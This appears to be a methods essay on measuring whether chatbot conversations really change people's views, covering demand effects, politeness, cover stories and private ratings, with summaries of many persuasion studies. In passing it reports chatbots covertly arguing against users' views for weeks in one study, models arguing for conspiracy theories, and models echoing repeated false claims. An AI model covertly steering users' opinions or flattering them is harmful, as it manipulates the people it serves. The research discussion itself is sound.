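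In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people were asked to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share who said they would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. Bunking (arguing for a theory) had much less effect on posts. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for a theory, belief rose by 23.2 points, more than it fell when the same model argued against one. Yet the share who would publish a supportive post rose by only 8.8 percentage points, which could be chance. The results for Grok 4 were similar. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell even when the model was instructed to raise it.

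Changes in belief and in sharing were correlated within individuals, at 0.41 after bunking and 0.34 after debunking. Squaring these gives the share of variation in one that the other can account for, about 17% and 12%. The rest could come from noise or from motives largely unrelated to belief. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious about posting something that may be false because it could damage their reputation. The difference between bunking and debunking was just as large among people whose own belief had not moved in the chatbot's direction, which fits that explanation.

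The researchers also argue that demand effects can't explain their results, because a wish to please should have changed both beliefs and posts. This assumes that the wish affects both equally. A participant might think the researcher wants a higher number on the belief scale but doubt that the researcher wants her to spread a conspiracy theory.

Nobody published any of these posts, for ethical reasons, so the choices had no real consequences. The experiment is evidence of what people say they would do in public, and it suggests that a real public action could be an even stricter test for some views than for others. A student might adopt the chatbot's definition of fairness in private but not want her flatmates to see her campaigning for it.

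### What a price can and cannot exclude

Suppose 100 students can each pay to have the revision replace their own definition in the handout. The designer will see who pays, and pleasing the designer is worth 20p to each student. The replacement itself is worth 60p to 20 students, 35p to 25 students and 10p to another 25. The remaining 30 prefer their own text and would have to be paid at least 10p to accept the revision. A student pays if the replacement and pleasing the designer are together worth more than the price.

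| Price | Would pay if nobody cared about pleasing the designer | Actually pay |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 70 | 100 |
| 50p | 20 | 45 |
| 70p | 0 | 20 |
| 90p | 0 | 0 |

Raising the price fails to separate the sincere students from the polite ones. More than half of those who pay 50p wouldn't if they weren't being polite, and at 70p this is true of everyone who pays. At 90p nobody pays, though 70 of the 100 students prefer the revision.

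But the price does reveal something that a free choice can't:

least the replacement can be worth to someone who pays = price − most that politeness is worth to her

If politeness is worth at most 20p to any student, everyone who pays 50p must value the replacement at 30p or more, so the 30 students who chose it purely out of politeness have dropped out. The researcher has to guess that 20p figure, and the guess matters most when the stakes are small, because someone might well give up £1 to avoid looking mean. Signing a petition has no obvious price, though the campaign emails that follow are something of a nuisance.

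A comparison group helps account for politeness towards the designer, but not for pressure from the chatbot's argument. Only the students in the conversation group have spent 15 minutes hearing why they should choose the revision, and they may have agreed to do so.

### What to measure alongside the choice

In a study of the room lottery, a researcher could ask students to rate the lottery privately before and after the conversation, then offer them two real petitions to the student union, one to keep the lottery and one to end it. Each student may sign either or neither. The petitions should ask for the same details, and neither the chatbot nor the designer should be able to see who signs what.

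Offering both sides makes it possible to separate a general increase in activity from a change in direction:

change in direction = (% signing for − % signing against) in the conversation group − the same difference in the comparison group

Suppose 20% of the comparison group sign a petition for the lottery and 10% sign one against it, while in the conversation group 30% sign for it and 20% against. The conversation raised the total share who signed from 30% to 50%, but the gap between the two sides is 10 points in both groups. A study with only the petition for the lottery would have reported that the chatbot increased support by 10 points.

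If the chatbot gets more of the lottery's existing supporters to sign but doesn't affect anyone else, the balance of signatures will shift without any change of view, and the calculation can't detect this. The researcher should therefore also compare the two groups separately for students who began in favour, against and undecided. An increase in signatures for the lottery among students who began against it can't come from mobilising existing supporters, so it is much better evidence that some students changed their minds.

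The ratings and the petitions can then disagree in informative ways:

| Private rating, compared with the comparison group | Signatures, compared with the comparison group | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Moves towards the chatbot | Move the same way | Changed view, or pressure strong enough to affect both |
| Moves towards the chatbot | Do not move | A polite rating, a change too weak to act on, or fear of being seen to sign |
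| Does not move | Move towards the chatbot | Mobilisation of existing supporters, or pressure to act |

If a study has only the signatures, the researcher can say that the conversation led more people to sign. To say what those people now prefer, she also needs the private ratings, the results broken down by starting view, and a later measurement that doesn't involve the chatbot.

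## Checking whether people answered to please the researcher

A student can rate the room lottery in private, away from the chatbot, and still give the answer she thinks the researcher wants. Research on this problem goes back to Martin Orne of Harvard Medical School, who wanted to know whether hypnosis gives an experimenter more control over people than they would accept without it. To find out, he needed a task so pointless that unhypnotised people would refuse to do it.

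In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) describes looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it or soon stop. He never found one. His team gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and took away their watches. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the participants did. The team then told people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still carried on for hours. When asked why, they said it must be a test of endurance or something similar.

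These trials were informal, with three or four people in each group, but they convinced Orne that participants want a study to succeed and want to be "good subjects". They try to work out what the experiment is meant to show and then help to show it, often unknowingly. He called the cues they rely on demand characteristics. These include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Every pre-post design provides such a cue because it gives the same test twice with something in between. Orne wrote that in this situation "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected".

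In a later experiment, Orne showed that cues alone can produce a result. Participants in two groups each spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, without any sensory deprivation. One group had signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button, as in studies of sensory deprivation. The researchers told the other group that they were controls. On 13 of 14 measures, the group with the panic button showed more of the supposed effects of sensory deprivation.

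### Guessing, wanting and being able

A participant can shift her answer to please the researcher only if three things are true:

- She guesses what the researcher hopes to find.
- She wants to help.
- She is able to adjust her answer in the right direction.

The average shift across a group is then:

average shift = share who guess the aim × share of those who want to help × share of those who can adjust × size of the adjustment

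Suppose 40% of students guess the study's aim, half of those want to help the researcher, and 80% of that half can tell which answer would help. If each of these students adds 10 points to their rating, the group's average rises by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.6 points.

Participants can also shift their answers away from what the researcher wants. Orne suspected that cues work best when they convey the study's purpose "effectively but not obviously". Someone who sees exactly what the researcher wants may overcorrect in trying to be honest, because she also wants the study to reach a correct conclusion.

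Comparing the groups removes only the demand effect that they share:

measured effect = true effect + demand effect in the conversation group − demand effect in the comparison group

The comparison can mislead if people in the two groups guess different aims for the study. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) gives an example. Suppose people would naturally give a stranger $4 out of $10, whether or not the stranger knows about the choice. When the stranger knows, people think the researcher wants generosity, so they give $5. When the stranger doesn't know, people think the researcher wants selfishness, so they give nothing. The experiment finds a difference of $5 when the true effect is zero. A chatbot study with a placebo conversation has the same weakness, because students who chatted about campus food have little reason to think anyone wants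 a higher rating for the lottery.

### Putting bounds on the demand effect

De Quidt and colleagues proposed creating demand effects on purpose and measuring how far they move people's answers. In a chatbot study, the method would go like this:

1. Assign people at random to the persuasive conversation or the comparison group, as usual.
2. Within each group, tell a random half that the researcher expects high ratings, and the other half that the researcher expects low ones.
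3. Collect the ratings and average them in each of the four subgroups.
4. Calculate a lower and an upper bound for the effect of the conversation.

The lower bound comes from the pair of subgroups that makes the conversation look weakest, and the upper bound from the pair that makes it look strongest:

lower bound = conversation group told "low" − comparison group told "high"

upper bound = conversation group told "high" − comparison group told "low"

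If the lower bound is above zero, a wish to please the researcher is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Subtracting one bound from the other also shows what determines the width of the range:

upper bound − lower bound = gap between "high" and "low" in the conversation group + the same gap in the comparison group

The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that the signals shift ratings in the intended direction on average, so that people told "high" do not give lower ratings than people told nothing. De Quidt and colleagues tested this by measuring the same people without a signal and then with one, and found that only about 5% clearly moved in the opposite direction. A chatbot study can test this assumption by adding subgroups that receive no signal.

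The second assumption is that people's natural answer, the one they would give with no wish to please anyone, lies between their answers under the two signals. Researchers can't check this directly because they don't observe the natural answer. The assumption fails if the study already shifts answers more than the opposing signal shifts them back. Suppose the conversation makes students add 8 points to please the researcher, and the note saying "low" removes only 3. Students told "low" would still answer 5 points above their natural answer, and the lower bound may be too high.

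The wording of the signal therefore matters a great deal. In seven experiments with about 19,000 people, de Quidt and colleagues tried two strengths of signal on 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money or working for pay. For the strong signal, they told people they would "do us a favor" by choosing a higher or lower option than they normally would. The gap between people asked to go high and people asked to go low was about 0.25 to 1 SD, depending on the task. For the weak signal, the researchers only said what they expected, and the gap was around 0.1 to 0.3 SD. The published version of the paper, *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), reports an average weak-signal gap of 0.13 SD and concludes that typical demand effects are "probably modest".

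A strong signal makes the second assumption safer but can give a range too wide to be useful. When the researchers used one to test whether performance pay makes people work harder, the bounds ran from 0.25 to 1.35 SD, which excludes zero but barely narrows down the size of the effect.

Even the weak signal would matter in chatbot research. If it produced a gap of 0.13 SD in both groups, and the ordinary estimate fell midway between the bounds, the bounds would be 0.13 SD above and below that estimate. In the petition experiments, the 0.20 SD effect of the information chatbots would then have a lower bound of 0.07 SD, and the 0.07 SD effect of the chatbots with random persuasion instructions would have a lower bound below zero.

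The experiments also cast some doubt on whether paying people for honest answers helps. De Quidt and colleagues found little evidence that people respond less to the signals when real money is at stake than when the choice is hypothetical. In the work task, they estimate that people valued pleasing the experimenter about as much as a 20% rise in pay.

Estimating the bounds also takes more participants. With four equal subgroups, each bound uses only half of the sample, so estimating it as precisely as the ordinary effect takes twice as many people. With two more subgroups that receive no signal, it takes three times as many.

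### What the large tests found

Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether a dishonest researcher could use the strong signal to erase a well-known result. One test used the finding that people overpay for long shots and underpay for near-certainties. Among 236 Pittsburgh students, those asked to go low still offered an average of $1.74 for a 1 in 10 chance of winning $10, which is worth $1 on average. Those asked to go high offered $6.11 for a 9 in 10 chance, which is worth $9. The strong signal did not erase or reverse any of the three directional results tested, either with students or in two online samples. But in the larger online samples it created an apparent effect where the researchers expected none, so a very small effect needs more caution than a large one.

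Political scientists have tested attitudes in a similar way. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five well-known experiments with over 12,000 people and told a random share of them what the experiment was meant to show. In one experiment, participants read an article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some versions stressed free speech. If participants wanted to please the researchers, the free-speech version should have had a larger effect on those who knew the experiment's purpose. On average, knowing the purpose made no detectable difference in any of the five experiments.

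Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people a bonus of 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, the bonus increased one effect by 14 percentage points and another by about five, though the second increase was of borderline significance. The bonus made no detectable difference in samples from the survey company Qualtrics. The researchers conclude that most participants are largely unable to produce demand effects, even when they have a reason to.

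In an objection that the statistician Andrew Gelman posted under the title *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention*, Gaurav Sood points out that many participants barely took in the hypothesis. In the rally experiment, stating it outright raised the share who could later pick it from a list by only 14 percentage points. If everyone in that extra 14% changed their answers enough to add 10 points to the effect among them, the overall effect would grow by 0.14 × 10 = 1.4 points, which would be easy to miss in an experiment of that size.

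Inattention still protects ordinary online surveys against answers meant to please the researcher, because people skim the instructions even when they mention a hypothesis. It protects much less in a study where people spend 15 minutes talking about a single topic. De Quidt and colleagues also found some evidence that attentive people respond more strongly to the signals.

Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, partly answer the objection, because their participants clearly picked up on the signals. The three experiments included 2,252 people in all. In the first, participants divided a dollar with a stranger. When the instructions said that the researchers expected generosity, 57% later identified that as the hypothesis, compared with 14% of people who received no signal. Yet the two groups gave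 almost the same amount, 35 and 32 cents. Signals also did not change people's answers to a moral dilemma. Woodley and colleagues combined the experiments and estimated that the likely demand effect was below 0.2 SD.

That figure is an average over everyone, including people whose beliefs about the hypothesis never changed. Across the three experiments, the signal for a higher answer changed the beliefs of about a third of participants. If only those participants responded to the signal, an average effect of 0.17 SD, the top of the researchers' confidence interval, would mean an effect of about 0.5 SD among them. The true effect may well be close to zero, but the data don't rule out a sizeable demand effect among people who know the study's aim.

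Other evidence does show an effect. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* (Coles and colleagues) combined 252 results from 52 studies that manipulated what participants knew about the hypothesis. On average, participants' responses shifted towards the hypothesis by 0.21 SD (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). The effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89 SD towards the hypothesis to 0.46 SD away from it. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter are shifts away from the hypothesis. A researcher therefore can't correct for demand by subtracting 0.21 SD from her result.

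Most of these studies took place in person with students, and Woodley and colleagues note that the effects were smaller online. The invented study of 24 students, with the designer in the room, resembles the older in-person experiments more than the online ones.

De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review this literature for economists in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* They conclude that good design is normally enough, that bounding works well when doubts remain, and that the potential impact of demand effects is "limited". This seems right for the experiments they have in mind, but it is less certain for a study in which a chatbot openly argues for one side.

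### When the chatbot's aim is obvious

About a third of Mummolo and Peterson's participants identified the hypothesis without help. After a chatbot praised a room lottery for 15 minutes, far more would probably identify it, and nearly all of them would know which answer supports it. In the earlier calculation, raising the share who guess the hypothesis from 40% to 95%, and the share who can adjust their answers from 80% to 100%, increases the average shift from 1.6 points to almost 5. If the comparison group chatted about campus food, subtracting its average shift removes little of this increase.

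People who know a chatbot is trying to persuade them may be less willing to go along with it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people talked with a chatbot that argued for a UK policy. Disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. If people had mainly been trying to give the expected answer, the disclosure should have made the chatbot appear more persuasive.

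This is encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers introduced the chatbot as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so participants could probably guess its aim even without the disclosure. The disclosure was also about the chatbot's aim, and a participant can resist a campaign while still hoping to help the researchers. Some participants may have complied while others resisted, with resistance having the larger effect.

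Another recent result can look like evidence of a large demand effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use as they liked. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. These covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved it by 21 points.

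The obvious attempt to persuade people worked and the hidden one hardly did. A wish to please the researcher, known as a demand effect, could explain this. But the researchers give a simpler explanation: the subject rarely came up in ordinary use. Most people in the hidden condition may therefore have heard few of the arguments. To isolate the demand effect, a study would have to give everyone the same arguments and vary only what they believed about the study's purpose.

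The third experiment by Woodley and colleagues came closer to this. People rated their warmth towards others who shared their politics, watched a series of flashing images, and gave the rating again. The researchers told each group that the images would make them feel warmer, less warm, or no different. Each image appeared for only 16 thousandths of a second, so the images themselves almost certainly had no effect. Average ratings changed by less than a quarter of a point out of 100 in every group, so asking people twice and telling them what change to expect was not enough to shift their ratings.

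Unlike participants in a chatbot study, most of these participants didn't think the images would affect anyone. A participant probably finds it easier to report a change of mind after a conversation full of reasons, because she can tell herself that the reasons convinced her.

Although none of the experiments that varied the researcher's stated expectations involved a chatbot, their results make it unlikely that a wish to please the researcher would explain a very large effect in an anonymous online study. It could explain an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 SD among students who have met the designer.

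### A question that asks people to reassess

The wording of the second question can make people more likely to answer to please the researcher. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied American opinion on defence spending in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. Participants described their opinion of public spending and rated defence spending from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase). They then talked with a chatbot that argued for less spending, argued for more, or stayed neutral. Afterwards, the researchers asked them "to reassess your opinion on public expenditures" and to rate defence spending again.

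The word "reassess" suggests that the first answer may need correcting, and a person who has just heard one side of an argument can tell which correction would make sense. Asking "What is your opinion on public expenditures?" both times would have avoided that suggestion.

| Chatbot | People | Average change on the 8-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for less spending | 99 | −0.44 |
| Neutral | 122 | −0.25 |
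| Argued for more spending | 115 | +0.18 |

About a third of the people in the neutral group changed their rating, and the group's average fell by a quarter of a point. The invitation to reassess may have contributed, but so may ordinary fluctuation or thinking about the budget throughout the chat. The study can't separate these explanations because everyone received the same wording.

Comparing against the neutral group also changes which chatbot appears to have worked. Within each group alone, only the fall after the chatbot that argued for less spending was statistically significant. Compared with the neutral group, however, that chatbot made a difference of only 0.19 points, which could be chance. The chatbot that argued for more spending made a difference of 0.43 points, which is unlikely to be chance.

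The comparison removes the effect of the wording only if "reassess" affected all three groups in the same way. The word suggests a change in either direction after a neutral chat, but a change towards the chatbot's view after a one-sided chat. A researcher could measure the effect of this difference by giving half of each group the "reassess" wording and the other half a plain repeat of the first question. Dropout also makes the comparison less certain, because the analysis left out 178 of the 514 people recruited, including those who sent the chatbot too few messages.

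### Cover stories

As a precaution, Wise and colleagues told participants only that they would interact with a chatbot, and did not draw attention to the attempt to persuade them. Other researchers use a cover story. Mummolo and Peterson mention researchers who studied racial attitudes but told participants the study was about "people and places in the news".

A cover story can't hide much when the chatbot is arguing for something. Participants may also disbelieve it, like the one who told Orne, "Psychologists always lie!" Those who believe it may try to help with the false aim instead. A true but general description, such as "a study of how people discuss everyday questions with AI", avoids most of these problems without deception. The researcher should also leave words such as "persuasion" and "attitude change" out of the recruitment notice and the page title.

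### Asking people what they think the study is about

Once participants have answered everything else, the researcher can ask them to guess the study's purpose. Orne warned that both sides have reasons to avoid a frank answer, because the researcher hopes to hear that the participant suspected nothing and the participant fears that knowing too much will spoil the data. He called this a "pact of ignorance". He advised starting with an open question, such as what the experiment was about, refusing to accept "I don't know", and asking about specific hypotheses only later. The interviewer should not know how the participant answered in the experiment.

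Some researchers use a rating scale instead. *Thought probes during prospective memory encoding* asked people to rate four statements from 1 to 7, including one about whether they had a good idea of the hypotheses. An average below 4 is supposed to mean that they were unclear about the hypotheses. But people can be confident and wrong, so the open question the study also asked is more useful.

Participants' guesses about what a study predicts are hard to interpret. *A fragile effect* describes an experiment on patience with money in which 15% of the 82 participants correctly guessed the predicted effect, and 12% both guessed it and showed it. The researchers reasonably concluded that too few people had guessed to explain the result. But about 10 of the 12 people who guessed correctly behaved as predicted. To tell whether guessing mattered, we would need to know how many of the other participants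 also behaved that way.

Even a clear difference between guessers and non-guessers would be ambiguous, because a student whose mind really changed may work out from her own experience that the study was about changing minds. Mummolo and Peterson avoided this problem by using people's guesses about an earlier, unrelated experiment. Those who had guessed correctly about that experiment showed an effect 6 percentage points larger in the second one, though the difference could be due to chance. Since they made up 38% of the sample, the difference would inflate the average effect by only two or three points, even if it were real and came entirely from people trying to please the researcher. A chatbot study could likewise begin with a short unrelated task and collect people's guesses about it.

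Orne also suggested describing the whole procedure to people who haven't taken part, asking them what they think the researcher is looking for, and having them answer the questions as if they had taken part. If 30 students who have never talked with the chatbot give ratings that rise as much as the real participants' ratings, the real rise could have come from a wish to please. A match doesn't prove that it did, because the students may have correctly predicted a genuine change.

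The simplest check is to ask people directly whether they gave the answers the researchers wanted. *Incidental exposure to hedonic and healthy food features affects food preferences* did this with a scale from 0 to 6. The typical answer was 0, and answers did not differ between treated and untreated people. The comparison is helpful, but someone eager to please will probably deny it.

### Outcomes that should not move

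Wise and colleagues also asked about spending on national security, crime prevention, schools, science and the environment. The changes in these ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups. If the chatbots had made people more inclined to move every slider, these ratings should have moved too.

A participant who wants to please could still go undetected if she guesses that the study is about defence spending, because she will change her answer on defence but not on schools. A stronger test asks a question that someone who wants to please would answer differently from someone who accepts the chatbot's argument. Suppose the chatbot argues that a lottery is fair when everyone needs a room equally. The researcher can then ask about a lottery in which some students are homeless. A student who has accepted the argument has no reason to rate this lottery more highly, but a student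 who thinks the researcher likes lotteries might.

Participants can also repeat the chatbot's language without agreeing with it. *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* (2026) had this problem because its questionnaire covered some of the same ideas as the chatbot's messages. The researchers recalculated their results without the questions closest to those messages and reported how much smaller the effects became. Participants also did a separate task without the AI, and raters who did not know which chatbot each person had used scored the quality of their strategies. A researcher studying definitions of fairness could drop any question that uses a phrase from the chatbot's argument.

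### A follow-up that looks unrelated

The researcher can repeat the question later in a survey that seems to have nothing to do with the chatbot. The lottery might appear among questions about library hours and bus routes, in a general student survey with a different sender and layout. A student who doesn't connect the two has no reason to give the answer the first researcher seemed to want. Both groups must receive the survey, and students should agree beforehand to let the researchers contact them again and link their answers.

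If the conversation group still rates the lottery more highly in the disguised survey, a wish to please the researcher is a poor explanation. If the difference has gone, the students may have been trying to please, or they may have forgotten the argument. To tell which, researchers could give some students the disguised survey and others, on the same day, a survey openly connected to the study. Forgetting should reduce the difference equally in both surveys, so a larger difference in the open one would point to a demand effect.

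The disguise may also fail. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (*How social media creators shape mass politics*, 2025) paid some Americans to follow left-leaning video creators for several months before and after the 2024 election. The quizzes used to check that people were watching asked only about non-political details, but 73% of participants still guessed the aim of the study. A disguised survey may be no more successful on a small campus, where students talk to each other.

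### People known to misreport

Since so many participants knew the aim, Chmel and colleagues looked for signs that this had influenced their answers. The researchers had predicted that following the creators would make people more politically active. Participants who wanted to please the researchers could easily have claimed that they had voted or attended a protest, but the groups that followed political creators did not report more participation than the other groups.

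The researchers also found that 28% of people had misreported whether they voted. If a habit of giving convenient answers had produced the study's results, the effects on political opinions should have been larger among these people, but the effects were nearly identical to those among everyone else.

The comparison is useful because it relies on what people did rather than on what they say about their own honesty. But a person may make a false claim about voting because she wants to look respectable or because she misremembers, and neither means that she would change her opinions to suit a researcher. Similar effects in the two groups therefore make a demand effect less likely but don't rule it out.

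A chatbot study can include its own version of this check by offering a link to further reading about the lottery, asking a few days later whether people opened it, and comparing their answers with the server log. A student who says she opened the page when she didn't has given at least one false but convenient answer. If the chatbot seems to have persuaded only students like her, the researcher should doubt that it persuaded anyone.

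## Checking whether people were agreeing with the chatbot or interviewer

Even when a cover story hides what a study is about, participants may agree with the chatbot or interviewer without being persuaded. Suppose a student believes she is testing how fast a new chat program responds. She doesn't know that anyone cares about her view of the room lottery, so there is no demand effect. But when the chatbot argues for the lottery and asks whether she agrees, she may still write "yes, good point" because it feels rude to contradict a helpful partner or because a yes will end the exchange sooner.

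Hiding the study's aim does nothing about this kind of compliance, but taking the partner away does help.

### Preferring the interviewer's phone

*Yours is Better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) describes two experiments in Bangalore with 450 men, some of them students at an elite science institute and the others auto rickshaw drivers. An interviewer played each man a 21-second music video on two identical smartphones, one after the other in random order. She told him that one phone used "my new player" and asked for his honest opinion on which looked better, or whether they looked the same. In fact, both phones used the same player. One interviewer was a local woman, and the other was a foreigner who needed a translator to talk with the drivers.

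| Interviewer and participants | Preferred the interviewer's phone | Preferred the other phone | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, drivers | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Local, drivers | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Foreign, students | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Local, students | 24 | 14 | 12 |

Overall, people were 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's phone as the other one. The ratio ranged from 1.7 when the local interviewer spoke to students to 5 when the foreign interviewer spoke to drivers.

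The students are the closest match to the invented study of 24 people. If the students who saw no difference had been forced to choose and had split evenly, 62% of all the students would have picked the interviewer's phone. In a group of 24, that is about 15 people, one fewer than chose the chatbot's revision.

In the second experiment, one clip was visibly worse, with far fewer pixels and half the frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither phone, 4 of 50 drivers and 1 of 50 students preferred the worse clip. When the foreign interviewer said the worse one was hers, 27 of 50 drivers and 10 of 50 students preferred it. When the local interviewer said the same, 18 of 50 drivers preferred it. The difference between the two interviewers was only just statistically significant, and it could have come from the foreigner's higher status, the translator's presence, or both.

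Many participants gave detailed technical reasons for preferring one of two identical videos. Dell and colleagues took this as a sign that the participants really believed the interviewer's version was better. That may be so, but people in the choice blindness experiments gave equally detailed reasons for choices they had never made. A participant who chose out of politeness would also have needed an answer when the interviewer asked why.

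A private ballot helps if people were only being polite. But if knowing who made the player changed how the video looked to them, they would give the same answer in private, and only hiding who made it would help. A chatbot study should therefore use both remedies.

### Politeness to a computer

People may feel less need to be nice to a program than to its designer. The classic evidence that they are polite to computers too comes from two experiments with 30 people each, which Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) reported in *Are People Polite to Computers?* The procedure relied on a rule of human manners, that people rate a person more kindly when that person is the one asking:

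1. A computer taught the participant some facts and then gave a test on them.
2. The computer marked the test and praised its own teaching.
3. The participant rated the computer's performance on that same computer, on an identical one elsewhere, or on paper.

People who answered on the same computer gave higher and more uniform ratings than the others, whether the computer used text or a voice.

Almost 25 years later, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the text version with 132 people at a Dutch university. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the theory that people automatically apply social rules to computers.) In the original, which had ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. In the replication, it was 5.7 on both.

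The original difference was about 1.6 SD, and the replication rules out anything close to that. Its 95% confidence interval runs from approximately −0.37 to 0.31 SD. That doesn't rule out a politeness effect of 0.2 SD, which would be as large as the information chatbots' effect on attitudes in the petition experiments. Heyselaar also points out that people today may assume all computers are connected, in which case they could have been polite on both machines.

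Neither experiment settles what happens with current chatbots. In both, the computer called itself "this computer", never "I", and showed no sign of emotion, whereas a chatbot writes like a person and may thank the student for her thoughts. Heyselaar suspects that people are polite only to technology that is still new to them, so politeness to chatbots might fade as well. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* cites her result but expects people to keep treating chatbots socially, because chatbots are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. A researcher can test this prediction by asking half the students for their rating inside the chat and the other half on a separate form.

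People's desire to please the designer is probably a bigger worry than their desire to please the chatbot. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people deferred more to an interviewer, and tried harder to please, when they believed the interviewer was a human rather than a computer.

### Public and private answers

People also adjust what they write when the others in a chat all hold the same view, even if the others are programs. Cleone Mitsui and Yuta Kawamura of Osaka Metropolitan University asked Americans to imagine that they had just started a job and that three colleagues had invited them to an informal group chat. Participants knew from the start that the colleagues were AI agents. In some chats all three agents took liberal positions on guns, immigration, abortion, compulsory childhood vaccination and teaching about gender, and in others they all took conservative ones.

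In Actu Alt Plus' *Chat de groupe* (2026), an AI model scored the positions expressed by 360 participants on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). The average was +0.21 in conservative chats and −0.56 in liberal ones. In a second experiment, which took people's own ideology into account, the averages were +0.12 and −0.38. Ideology explained 22% of the differences between people, and the mood of the chat explained 4%.

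These scores describe what people wrote in front of the group, so *People shift their political opinions to match the room* (Dolan, 2026) presents the experiments as evidence that people don't always say what they privately believe. A participant who softened her position on guns may have kept her opinion, or the agents may have persuaded her a little. She may also have been playing a new employee, as the instructions asked her to. A private rating after the chat would help to separate these explanations.

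People's private views can change more than their public statements do. *Believed but Not Said (2026)* summarises the classic research on groups, which found that majorities mainly produce public agreement without private change, while minorities shift private judgement more than public behaviour. A student might dispute everything the chatbot writes and later decide that one of its points was right. A researcher who reads only the transcript would underestimate how much that student had changed, and would overestimate the change in a student who agreed out of politeness.

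### When the chatbot moves instead

A conversation can also end in agreement because the chatbot changed its position. Suppose a student gives the room lottery 4 out of 10 because it ignores people with medical needs. The chatbot begins by arguing that a pure lottery is completely fair. When she objects, it suggests letting students with medical needs choose first and drawing lots for the remaining rooms. She writes that this sounds fair, but she would have said the same before the conversation, and she would still give a pure lottery a 4.

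As long as the two sides don't move past each other:

reduction in disagreement = person's movement towards the chatbot + chatbot's movement towards the person

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how much people and a chatbot influenced each other. They recruited 266 Americans and gave each a controversial question, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued against the person's initial opinion for at least ten minutes, with or without information about the person's background. A control group read a fixed statement of the opposing view and could search the web. Afterwards, the researchers also had the model rate the question in light of the conversation.

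On a five-point scale, the chatbot without background information moved by 1.19 points on average. The people who talked with it moved by 0.87, compared with 0.75 in the control group, so the conversation seems to have added almost nothing. With background information, the chatbot moved further, by 1.48 points.

But these averages include only the size of each change, not its direction. Suppose that without any chatbot, half of the participants would drift up by a point and the other half down by a point, so the average movement is 1. If a chatbot pulls everyone up by half a point, the changes become +1.5 and −0.5, and the average movement is still 1, so this measure misses an effect on every participant.

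Something similar may have happened here. The average distance between people and the chatbot without background information fell by 1.75 points, from 3.46 to 1.71. The chatbot's own movement can explain at most 1.19 points of that, so the people must have moved towards it by at least 0.56 points on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the distance fell by 1.77 points more than in the control group, which implies that it hardly changed in the control group. The chatbot moved more than the people did, but their conclusion that human opinions "barely shifted" is probably too strong.

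Other models may adapt more or less than this one. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports that seven models affirmed a repeated false claim in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. According to UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), GPT-4 agreed with people more often than human persuaders did. But in a study of Boston Consulting Group staff described by MIT Sloan, a model defended its answer harder the more people challenged it. A researcher therefore needs to check the chatbot in her own study, for example by having raters score its first and last messages without knowing which came first.

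The final question should concern a position that was fixed before the conversation, such as the pure lottery. "Do you agree with the chatbot?" is a poor question because the chatbot's position may have changed. The final choice in the invented study has the same problem. If the chatbot writes its revision after hearing a student's objections, she may choose it because it contains her own idea.

### Collecting an answer the partner can't see

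The following procedure removes most of the pressure to agree and measures some of what is left:

1. Close the chat and ask for the final answer on a separate form, without the chatbot's name or messages. Tell students truthfully that neither the chatbot nor its designer will see what each person answered.
2. Keep the designer out of the room. Someone with no stake in the result should read a fixed script that doesn't mention who built the chatbot.
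3. If the study is large enough, vary who asks the final question, at random.
4. After the rating, have students restate their view in their own words, with the transcript out of sight.
5. Compare those words with the student's own transcript and with another student's.

For the third step, some students could answer the chatbot in the chat, others on a form that carries its name but that it will never receive, and the rest on a plain form. The comparison group, who chatted about campus food, should get the same three versions, in case people simply give higher ratings to a chatbot. With invented numbers, the average rise in ratings of the lottery might be:

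| Who asks | After discussing the lottery | After discussing campus food | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot, in the chat | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| A form with the chatbot's name | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| A plain form | 7 | 3 | 4 |

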